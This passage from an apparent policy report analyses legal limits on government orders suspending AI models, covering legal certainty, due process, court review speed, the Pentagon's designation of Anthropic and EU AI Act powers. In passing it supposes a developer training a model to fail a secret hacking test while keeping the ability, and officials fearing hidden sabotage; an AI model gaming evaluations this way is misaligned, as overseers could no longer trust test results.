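A better test would use Amazon's method to see whether Fable 5 can complete attack tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and the other available models cannot. If it can, the administration was right about the added risk, but if it fails repeatedly, the order was preventing very little. No such result is public, so the administration's broader claim remains unproven, while the public evidence on the tasks Amazon reported favours Anthropic. Government testers had access to the model and could probably have run the comparison within days. If the law had required it in the first week, officials would have had either a much stronger case for keeping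 Fable 5 offline or a reason to lift the order before the end of June.

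## Whether developers and users can know the rules in advance

A standard of evidence protects developers only if they can find out what it is before they spend months and a lot of money on a model. Lawyers call this legal certainty. It means that people bound by a rule should be able to find it and understand it well enough to plan. It also means that officials should not punish people for something they did before the rule existed, and should treat like cases alike.

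### What legal certainty requires

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out these demands in *The Morality of Law* (1964) through the story of a well-meaning king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. For instance, Rex decides cases without any general rule, then writes a code but keeps it secret, and later publishes a code but ignores it when he judges cases. Fuller thought that a total failure in any one of the eight ways leaves a country with no legal system at all, but that lesser failures are a matter of degree.

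He thought lawmakers sometimes do better to borrow a common-sense standard from ordinary life than to write a precise definition. Most drivers know roughly what careless driving looks like, but nobody has comparable experience of an "unacceptable risk" from a chatbot.

American courts strike down laws so vague that people must guess at their meaning or officials can enforce them as they please. They tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court reasoned that a company can take advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. The Court is stricter about criminal penalties and limits on speech, and an order against an AI model may involve both. Even then, broad security terms can survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a criminal ban on "material support"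 for foreign terrorist groups because the term was clear enough when applied to what the plaintiffs planned to do.

American doctrine also requires fair notice, but it protects companies much better from surprise punishments than from surprise bans. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside a regulator's indecency findings because the regulator had changed its policy after the broadcasts. A developer fined for an earlier release could rely on that case, but it would have helped Anthropic very little in June. The Commerce Department threatened penalties only for what Anthropic did after receiving the letter, which itself gave notice, and did not punish the company for the three days Fable 5 had been on sale.

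The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction on a right such as free expression is "prescribed by law". Since *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), this test has required that people be able to find the law and, with legal advice if necessary, foresee its consequences to a reasonable degree. In *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* (2002), which concerned a deportation on national security grounds, the court accepted that a state cannot list every threat in advance. Bulgaria still lost because no independent body could examine whether the man was a threat. On this approach, a government can use a vaguely worded power only if it accepts strong outside checks.

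The export regulation that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited for the June order was public, including its phrase "an unacceptable risk". But companies could not foresee that he would use it to stop all foreign use of a hosted model, because the department's published opinions on cloud software suggested otherwise. This resembles Rex's last failure, in which the king judges by something other than his published code.

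### A threshold that developers cannot see

The threshold for a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 is classified. The law firm Linklaters warned that developers may not know the precise threshold until officials have made a determination.

A developer can ask in advance whether its model would be covered, but it could not hold officials to their answer. The order's text in the Federal Register states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States.

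The leaked part of the definition does not help much. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

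A European case shows how a court might treat an unpublished rule. In 2005, staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave his plane because he had tennis rackets in his cabin bag. The European Commission had listed the banned items in an unpublished annex to a security regulation. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals because it had not been published. The ruling did not require airports to reveal how their staff search for weapons.

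The US Freedom of Information Act contains a similar protection. Agencies must publish their general rules, and they cannot use an unpublished rule against somebody who had no actual notice of it. The companies that officials briefed on the framework in August arguably had notice, but a start-up they did not brief had none. The government could reply that a voluntary framework imposes no duties, which is reasonable as long as staying out has no consequences. However, officials have suggested that they might use export controls against a company that does not cooperate.

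### Whether secrecy is necessary

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports two defences of keeping the framework private: national security and ongoing changes to the document. The second is weak because agencies can publish a dated version and replace it later.

The security argument for secrecy is stronger, at least for the details of a test, which developers and attackers could exploit. For example, a developer with a copy of the simulated company network that officials use could train its model to fail there, and the model might still break into other networks. A foreign intelligence service might even learn from an exact passing score which attacks American agencies cannot yet stop.

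Publishing the general standard is much safer. Suppose the public rule covers any model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. If a developer doesn't know which networks officials will test its model on, it can avoid the rule only by making the model worse at breaking into networks, which is what the officials want. Neil Chilson, now at the Abundance Institute, made the same distinction to Mitchell, seeing possible reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

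Hidden standards also make it hard to detect unequal treatment. If one company's model goes on sale while officials hold back a similar one, outsiders cannot tell whether the models differed or officials favoured one company. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

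Companies that already know the rules may be happy with this arrangement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from comprehensive regulation. In September, 28 groups, including the progressive Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions of the framework.

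### Public criteria with secret tests

Export controls offer a compromise. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that officials have for decades published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while classifying their assessment methods. It proposes the same for AI, with a public list of the capabilities that lead to a review.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read a key length off the design, whereas a model's measured hacking ability depends on the test. Two honest laboratories may disagree because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. Public criteria would therefore leave many developers unsure about borderline models. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by giving a developer a written answer that binds the government for, say, six months unless new evidence emerges. The executive order already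 lets developers ask, so the main change would be making the answer binding.

Lawyers and employees with security clearances could also read the classified threshold on a company's behalf and check whether officials had applied it correctly. But they could not pass on most of what they learned to the engineers, who need to know what went wrong to fix the model. Small developers may have no cleared staff.

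An unclassified summary would be more useful to the engineers. It could state that the model completed a long network attack in six of ten attempts with its safeguards running, without identifying the simulated target. De Mooy would require a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow redactions. She would also require annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. A developer could learn much about the standard from a few years of such decisions. The government may have moved in the opposite direction. De Mooy notes that, days after the President signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

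### When sharing a test result can lead to an order

Even clear rules work badly if developers hide the facts officials need to apply them. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch, and the government then asked for a limited release. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and still received the June letter. Other developers could conclude that openness does not protect them and may harm them.

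The Atlantic Council's plan to keep volunteered information out of review thresholds might ease that worry. But going further and forbidding officials to act on anything a developer discloses would be a mistake, because a company could then protect a dangerous model by reporting it first.

Aviation has a better arrangement. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. But if the reports reveal a faulty part, the regulator can still ground the aircraft. An AI law could likewise exempt developers from fines for weaknesses they promptly report, while still letting officials restrict the model if the danger is serious enough.

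Losing a model may cost a developer more than any fine. Suppose a shutdown would cost it $50 million, and reporting a jailbreak raises the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points. Reporting then costs $5 million on average. If officials would discover a concealed jailbreak one time in five, the fine for hiding it must exceed $25 million for reporting to be cheaper. If a guaranteed chance to fix the problem first halves the added risk of a shutdown, the necessary fine falls to $12.5 million. A right to attempt a fix can therefore encourage reporting as well as protect the company.

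A developer can still avoid bad results by not running the tests that might produce them. To prevent this, the law would have to require some tests, preferably run by outsiders.

### Definitions that go out of date

Lawmakers often define the models they want to regulate by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. Developers can estimate this before training starts, which makes the rule unusually predictable. De Mooy notes that an earlier federal rule and California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. She considers compute useful for deciding which models to examine but a poor measure of their danger, partly because further training can add new abilities without pushing a model over the threshold.

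Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Barnett estimated, as described earlier, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁵ next year at the slow rate and under 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast one. Either way, a developer could build its equivalent a year from now without reaching the American threshold. The EU's lower threshold would still cover an equivalent model for about two years at the slow rate, but for only about seven months at the fast one.

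Thresholds based on revenue or research spending have a similar weakness. A small company might use distillation to gain some of a leading model's dangerous abilities cheaply, without crossing either threshold. A rich company's large translation model could cross every threshold and still be of no use to an attacker.

A relative definition does not become outdated in the same way. The Center for American Progress calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark" because the word describes models that match or exceed the best ones available. But a model can drop out of the definition when a rival releases something better, even though it is no less dangerous. A developer planning next year's model would also have to guess what its competitors will have released by then.

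De Mooy proposes combining a compute threshold with tests of dangerous capabilities and letting officials update the criteria. She also notes that groups of AI agents working together can create risks that no assessment of a single model captures. Updates let the rule follow such changes, but each one leaves developers with less certainty. If an agency lowers the threshold halfway through a nine-month training run, a project that was exempt when it began can become subject to the rules before it finishes. Congress could reduce this problem by having the agency revise the threshold once a year, after public comment, and apply each revision only to training runs that begin later.

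Slightly outdated coverage rules are tolerable if they decide only who must file reports and undergo routine tests. They are much more dangerous if they also limit the emergency power, because officials could not use it against a small model that turned out to be very harmful. Emergency orders should therefore depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much it cost to train.

### Customers who build on a model

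The developer at least receives the order, but a bank or hospital that has built its software on the model may learn of it only when the software stops working. In their August letter, the five senators predicted that customers who cannot foresee such interruptions will "plan around that uncertainty", perhaps by choosing Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The rise shows at most what investors expected, and does not establish that customers switched.

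The executive order alone had led lawyers to begin advising customers about this dependence. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, recommend that companies know which models their products rely on, avoid promising features that need an unreleased model, and make it possible to switch models. They also suggest that companies watch for the order's voluntary terms to reappear as security or sourcing requirements in customer contracts, and leave room in their own commitments to meet those requirements. This advice concerns government reviews before release, which leave existing models running. A withdrawal is worse for customers because it removes a model they already use, so these preparations matter more.

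Even with a subscription to a second model, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records has to adjust its instructions for the replacement and check the new summaries for errors. If it does this only after an order arrives, it may be without the tool for weeks. The choice of replacement also matters, because although Anthropic's older models remained available in June, a measure against the whole company could remove those as well.

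Officials usually cannot give the public long notice of an emergency restriction, because attackers could use the time before it takes effect. They can still tell customers on the first day which functions are affected, when the order will expire unless renewed, and whether an earlier version of the model may stay online. If the danger is limited to certain uses or accounts, they could give other customers a few days to switch to an alternative. A hospital that knew an order would last at most 30 days could decide whether to do the work by hand for a month or pay for a replacement.

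Contracts can settle who bears the cost of a government suspension. A customer might ask for a refund while service is suspended, a right to leave after a set number of days, and prompt notice of any order that affects its service. A provider will probably want to be excused from liability for obeying the government. Most commercial contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many companies have agreed to such terms since June. Even a generous contract binds the provider but not the government, which is why Legion LegalTech, the customer that claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, sued the government.

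## Whether courts and legislatures can check an order in time

A lawsuit helps a developer or its customers only if a judge rules while the model is still offline. The June shutdown lasted nineteen days and ended before any court ruled on it. A faster check is possible in principle, but it depends on what the Constitution requires officials to do first and how quickly judges work.

### Whether the hearing comes before the order

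The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without "due process of law", which normally means notice and a chance to answer beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits before getting an oral hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him using a test that judges still apply. They weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
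- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far a better one would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure.

Eldridge lost partly because the decision rested on doctors' reports that he could answer in writing, and because he would get back pay if he won later. A developer is usually worse placed, because it will rarely recover lost sales from the government even if a court later finds the shutdown unlawful.

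In an emergency, officials may act before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The closest precedent for an AI order may be *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which upheld a law letting federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

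The later hearing has to be prompt. New York suspended a racehorse trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted the immediate suspension but struck down the procedure, because Barchi could have served his whole penalty before anyone decided whether he was at fault. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, four days longer than Barchi's suspension.

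The Court was more tolerant of delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), where a suspended bank president might wait 90 days for a decision. The FRONTIER Act's 40 days would fit within that limit. But a grand jury had already indicted the banker, so someone other than the regulator had reviewed the evidence. Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce would have reviewed it, so a developer could argue that its case is closer to Barchi's.

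Courts have applied the same principles to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, reviews the precedents. The Treasury may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because a group with warning could move it. But in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a military company. Unless officials show a particular need for urgency, they must first give notice, disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing.

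The need to surprise a terrorist group can be a reason to skip a hearing, but it hardly applies to a hosted model, because officials can tell the developer about a jailbreak in private without alerting attackers. That leaves lack of time as the main justification. In June, officials were on the phone with Anthropic before they imposed the controls, and they could have sent the company a written summary of the evidence and asked for a reply the same day.

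The government could also argue that an export order takes away nothing the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That would be a reasonable answer to a complaint about losing foreign customers, but a poor one if officials know that the company must also cut off its American customers.

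### How fast courts have ruled

Courts have reviewed several comparable measures. The times below run from the lawsuit to the first significant ruling.

| Case | Power used | Time to first ruling | Result | In force before the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) | Review of foreign investment | About 5 months | Judge dismissed most claims; company won on appeal after 22 months | Yes |
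| *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | 29 days | Ban blocked | No |
| *TikTok v. Trump* (2020) | IEEPA | 9 days | Ban on new downloads blocked | No |
| *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021) | 1998 law on Chinese military companies | 42 days | Label and investment ban blocked | Label only |
| *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | 2024 law requiring a sale or a ban | 7 months | Law upheld, and again by the Supreme Court six weeks later | No |
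| Anthropic's San Francisco case (2026) | Military procurement law and a presidential directive | 17 days | Measures blocked | Yes |
| Anthropic's Washington case (2026) | General procurement law | 30 days | Court refused to suspend the label | Yes |

Only two of these rulings came within nineteen days. If Anthropic had sued over the June order on Monday 15 June, and the judge had ruled as quickly as the San Francisco court did, the ruling would have come on 2 July, a day after Fable 5 returned.

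A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but would probably have to decide before seeing much of the government's evidence. Few judges would restore access to a model that quickly after officials had called it a cyber weapon.

The fastest ruling, in the first TikTok case, shows how much a deadline helps a judge rule in time. The government had announced when the ban would begin, and the judge blocked it hours beforehand. The WeChat ruling came a day before that ban was due to start, and the Xiaomi ruling came three days before investors had to stop buying the company's shares. When an order takes effect on delivery, the judge has no such deadline, and the company loses business while it waits for a ruling.

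The plaintiffs who won early rulings were also challenging measures that were overbroad or based on weak evidence. The Pentagon labeled Xiaomi a military company based on the company's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. In the WeChat case, the judge found little evidence that banning the app for all users was necessary, and pointed to narrower options such as keeping it off government devices. The 2024 TikTok law was harder to challenge because Congress wrote it after years of concern about the app and gave the company 270 days before the ban began.

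A company can win a procedural challenge to an order and still not get the order overturned. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind-farm projects near restricted Navy airspace in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given the company a chance to rebut it, but the law did not let judges review the President's finding of danger. Ralls settled the following year without a court ruling that returned the wind farms.

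### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The fullest recent test of judicial review began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

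On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. In the district court in San Francisco, it challenged the two announcements and the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which covers suppliers to the military's national security systems. It had to challenge the other designation, under section 4713 of title 41, directly in the D.C. Circuit.

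In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under the statute.

Her judgment is good evidence for the value of hearing a company first. The government justified its action only with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge concluded that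 Anthropic could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding. Michael also emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a contract.

The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version. The judge answered that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

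Anthropic won on some claims, but the judge ruled against it on those about five agencies, including the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that their steps to stop using Claude were final. Courts can generally review agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) only once it is final. An official could try the same defence by calling a restriction on a model "provisional". The developer would reply that a binding order with immediate penalties is final in practice.

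The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to move quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military buys AI during a war. They heard the case on 19 May and upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed.

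ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The judges read section 4713 as depending on what the company did, not why. They said they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco judgment. The two statutes do differ, since section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" one.

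Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of danger that lets the Pentagon blacklist it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's treatment of procedure may matter most for future orders. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the Pentagon skipped steps that section 4713 requires. According to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, the majority considered any shortfalls harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). If the petition describes the ruling fairly, this rule is troubling because the more determined an official is to act, the more easily the government can say that listening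 to the company would have made no difference.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

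### Deference and secret evidence

Judges defer to officials most on predictions of danger, which judges feel least able to make themselves. They defer less on what a statute means, and less still when officials have clearly not done the work needed to support their decision. A challenge to the June order would not have involved the Pentagon's choice of suppliers in wartime, which counted against Anthropic in its Washington case. But a judge would still have had to weigh one company's revenue against possible attacks on hospitals, and would probably have hesitated to overrule the Commerce Department.

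Requiring officials to write down their reasons when they issue an order is useful even if judges defer, because judges normally assess an agency's action on the reasons it gave when it acted. In the San Francisco lawsuit, the government's explanation changed, which helped persuade the judge that the original one was a pretext. Officials who must describe a jailbreak in writing on the first day cannot easily cite a different danger a month later.

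If the evidence is secret, the government can ask to show it to the judge alone, and courts often allow this in national security cases. But in *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness to an Islamic charity, for example by giving it an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. Judges can also decline to rely on secret evidence, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland*, which it decided on the public record alone.

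Evidence about a model often includes both a method of misuse and intelligence about who is using it, and the law could treat the two differently. The method consists of the prompts that got past the safeguards and the answers that came back. Showing it to the developer's engineers gives away few secrets, because the developer owns the model and has to fix it. The intelligence about who is using the method might expose an American source. A judge could review that intelligence without the company present and still let the company test the evidence about the method. The judge would need technical help, because no one would be there to challenge the government's reading of the secret evidence. The court could appoint an independent expert with a security clearance, but finding one might take longer than the shutdown lasts.

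### Whether users and customers can sue

A developer that hopes to get its model back through negotiation has good reason not to sue, so a customer may have to sue instead. To have standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, the customer must show a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling would probably remedy.

Users have blocked app bans in court before. WeChat users stopped the ban on that app in a suit in which its Chinese owner, Tencent, took no part. In October 2020, three TikTok creators won an injunction in Pennsylvania against the wider ban on TikTok. Businesses can also challenge rules imposed on other companies. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales.

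An American company that lost access to Fable 5 had a similar case, although the order named only foreigners. In a 2019 census case, the Supreme Court accepted that people can sue over a government measure when it harms them through the predictable reactions of others. Anthropic could not offer the model only to US citizens, so a worldwide shutdown was a highly predictable reaction to the order.

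Standing to sue does not give customers a right to be heard by the agency first. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a nursing home wanted a hearing before the government withdrew its approval of the home, which would force them to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the government was acting against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. A hospital that relies on Claude could therefore argue in court that an order was unlawful, but it probably could not argue that officials should have consulted it.

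Informal requests are much harder for users to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, largely because they could not show that the officials were responsible for the removals rather than the platforms' own policies. Someone who had to wait for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI agreed to a limited release would face the same difficulty, although OpenAI said publicly it was acting at the government's request.

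Unlike the Pentagon's designation, the June order was also protected from review by the 2018 export law. That law exempts the department's actions under it from the APA, the statute on which most challenges to federal agencies rest. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials went plainly beyond their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court called the second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The exemption therefore makes Legion LegalTech's suit over the meaning of "export" considerably harder to win. Congress could remove it for orders against AI models in a single sentence, which might help developers more than a new procedure would.

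A lawsuit can also continue after the government withdraws the order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that removing a man from the No Fly List did not end his lawsuit, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Legion could cite that case, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. A ruling months later would not make up for the week Legion lost, but it could stop officials from using the same power again.

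### Who has to act when an order expires

A time limit can end an order without a lawsuit, but only if officials cannot keep renewing the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, could suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days. It kept one Canadian company's shares off the market for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not issue consecutive orders based on the same facts. The Court also refused to treat the case as over when the last suspension ended, because orders that short would nearly always expire before a court could rule. An investor, Samuel Sloan, brought the case, not the company.

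The FRONTIER Act's ban on a second provisional order would make Sloan's principle part of AI law. But the Secretary could keep renewing a final order every 90 days, as long as he made a new finding each time.

The National Emergencies Act shows that emergency powers can last for decades when the official who holds them also renews them. Under the 1976 law, an emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, which Presidents have routinely done. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades.

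Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, which the President could not veto. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made such votes unconstitutional, so Congress now needs a resolution that the President signs, or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 votes to override were well short of two thirds. No such resolution became law until 2023, when President Biden signed one ending the Covid-19 emergency a month before he planned to end it himself.

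The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on AI models. After *Chadha*, the President could veto an override, and 34 senators could then keep the order in force by voting to sustain the veto. If orders lapsed unless Congress approved them, supporters of a restriction would have to win the votes to keep it.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. At the 80% threshold, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman wanted emergency measures to become harder to keep as the shock wore off, so that a government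 could not maintain them with only its own party's support.

Under this scheme, legislators would have had to vote on the June order once, about a week before the shutdown ended. They might have had to decide about a jailbreak that few of them understood, and a company could lobby them far more easily than it could lobby a judge. Requiring rising majorities makes sense if an emergency fades, but a dangerous model stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. After six months, a minority could put the model back on the market by blocking renewal of the order. The scheme would suit the general power better than individual orders. Congress could let the power lapse after, say, two years unless a growing majority renewed it, and leave individual orders to the courts.

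### What Congress has obtained since June

Congress can also ask questions, but so far it has obtained only some information and no published rules. The most useful public answer to the four House members' letter of 18 June came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place. By then Fable 5 was back online, and members did not get the department's evaluation of the risk.

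The five senators' letter in August did not get the voluntary framework published either. They belonged to the minority party, which normally needs the majority's help to issue a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony).

That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees in both chambers. They will be able to demand the evaluation behind the June order and the text of the framework. But officials can resist, and courts enforce subpoenas no faster than they review orders. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed President Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

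## How the European Union and other governments limit the same power

Other governments have legal powers to cut off users' access to an AI service, and some have used them. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

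The process can start with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had already met by then, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under Article 90, in the text published by the European Commission, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must give the facts and reasons, and at least half the members plus one must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission does not have to act on an alert and can act without one.

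Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model if this material isn't enough to determine whether the provider is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of national representatives.

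The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for as much access as the provider's own staff have, including the model weights. Testers can also make the provider turn off logs that would show what the testers are doing. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners with any AI provider or have worked for one in the past year.

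Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It also lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach that condition to withdrawal. Under the literal wording, officials need less evidence to take a model off the market than to demand better safeguards. EU judges would probably reject that result because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but a developer would have to go to court to find out.

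Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The provider can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can close the matter by making them binding in a formal decision. This process would have been an improvement on June, when the two sides settled their terms in private. But it would not give the developer much more certainty, because the Commission can reopen proceedings if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

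### Hearings, interim bans and the EU courts

*Article 94* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the procedural rights in an existing product-safety law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If officials had given Anthropic notice under this rule on Friday 12 June, the reply period would normally have run until at least 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5.

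In an emergency, the Commission can act before hearing the provider. It must then hear the provider "as soon as possible" and review the measure promptly, but the law sets no fixed deadline for either step.

The implementing regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission needs an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning evidence of a breach that appears sufficient before the provider has responded. It would have to identify the duty the provider had broken, and a narrow jailbreak might not show that the provider had broken one. This requirement protects a careful developer better than a test based on risk alone. However, the Commission could not use these interim measures against a developer that had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model, and would have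 to rely on Article 93 instead.

The regulation sets no expiry date for an interim ban, so a ban could outlast the 45 days that the US FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. The Commission made the regulation under two articles of the EU AI Act that let it write rules on evaluations and on fining proceedings. Neither article mentions interim bans, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the AI Act already includes the greater power to withdraw a model.

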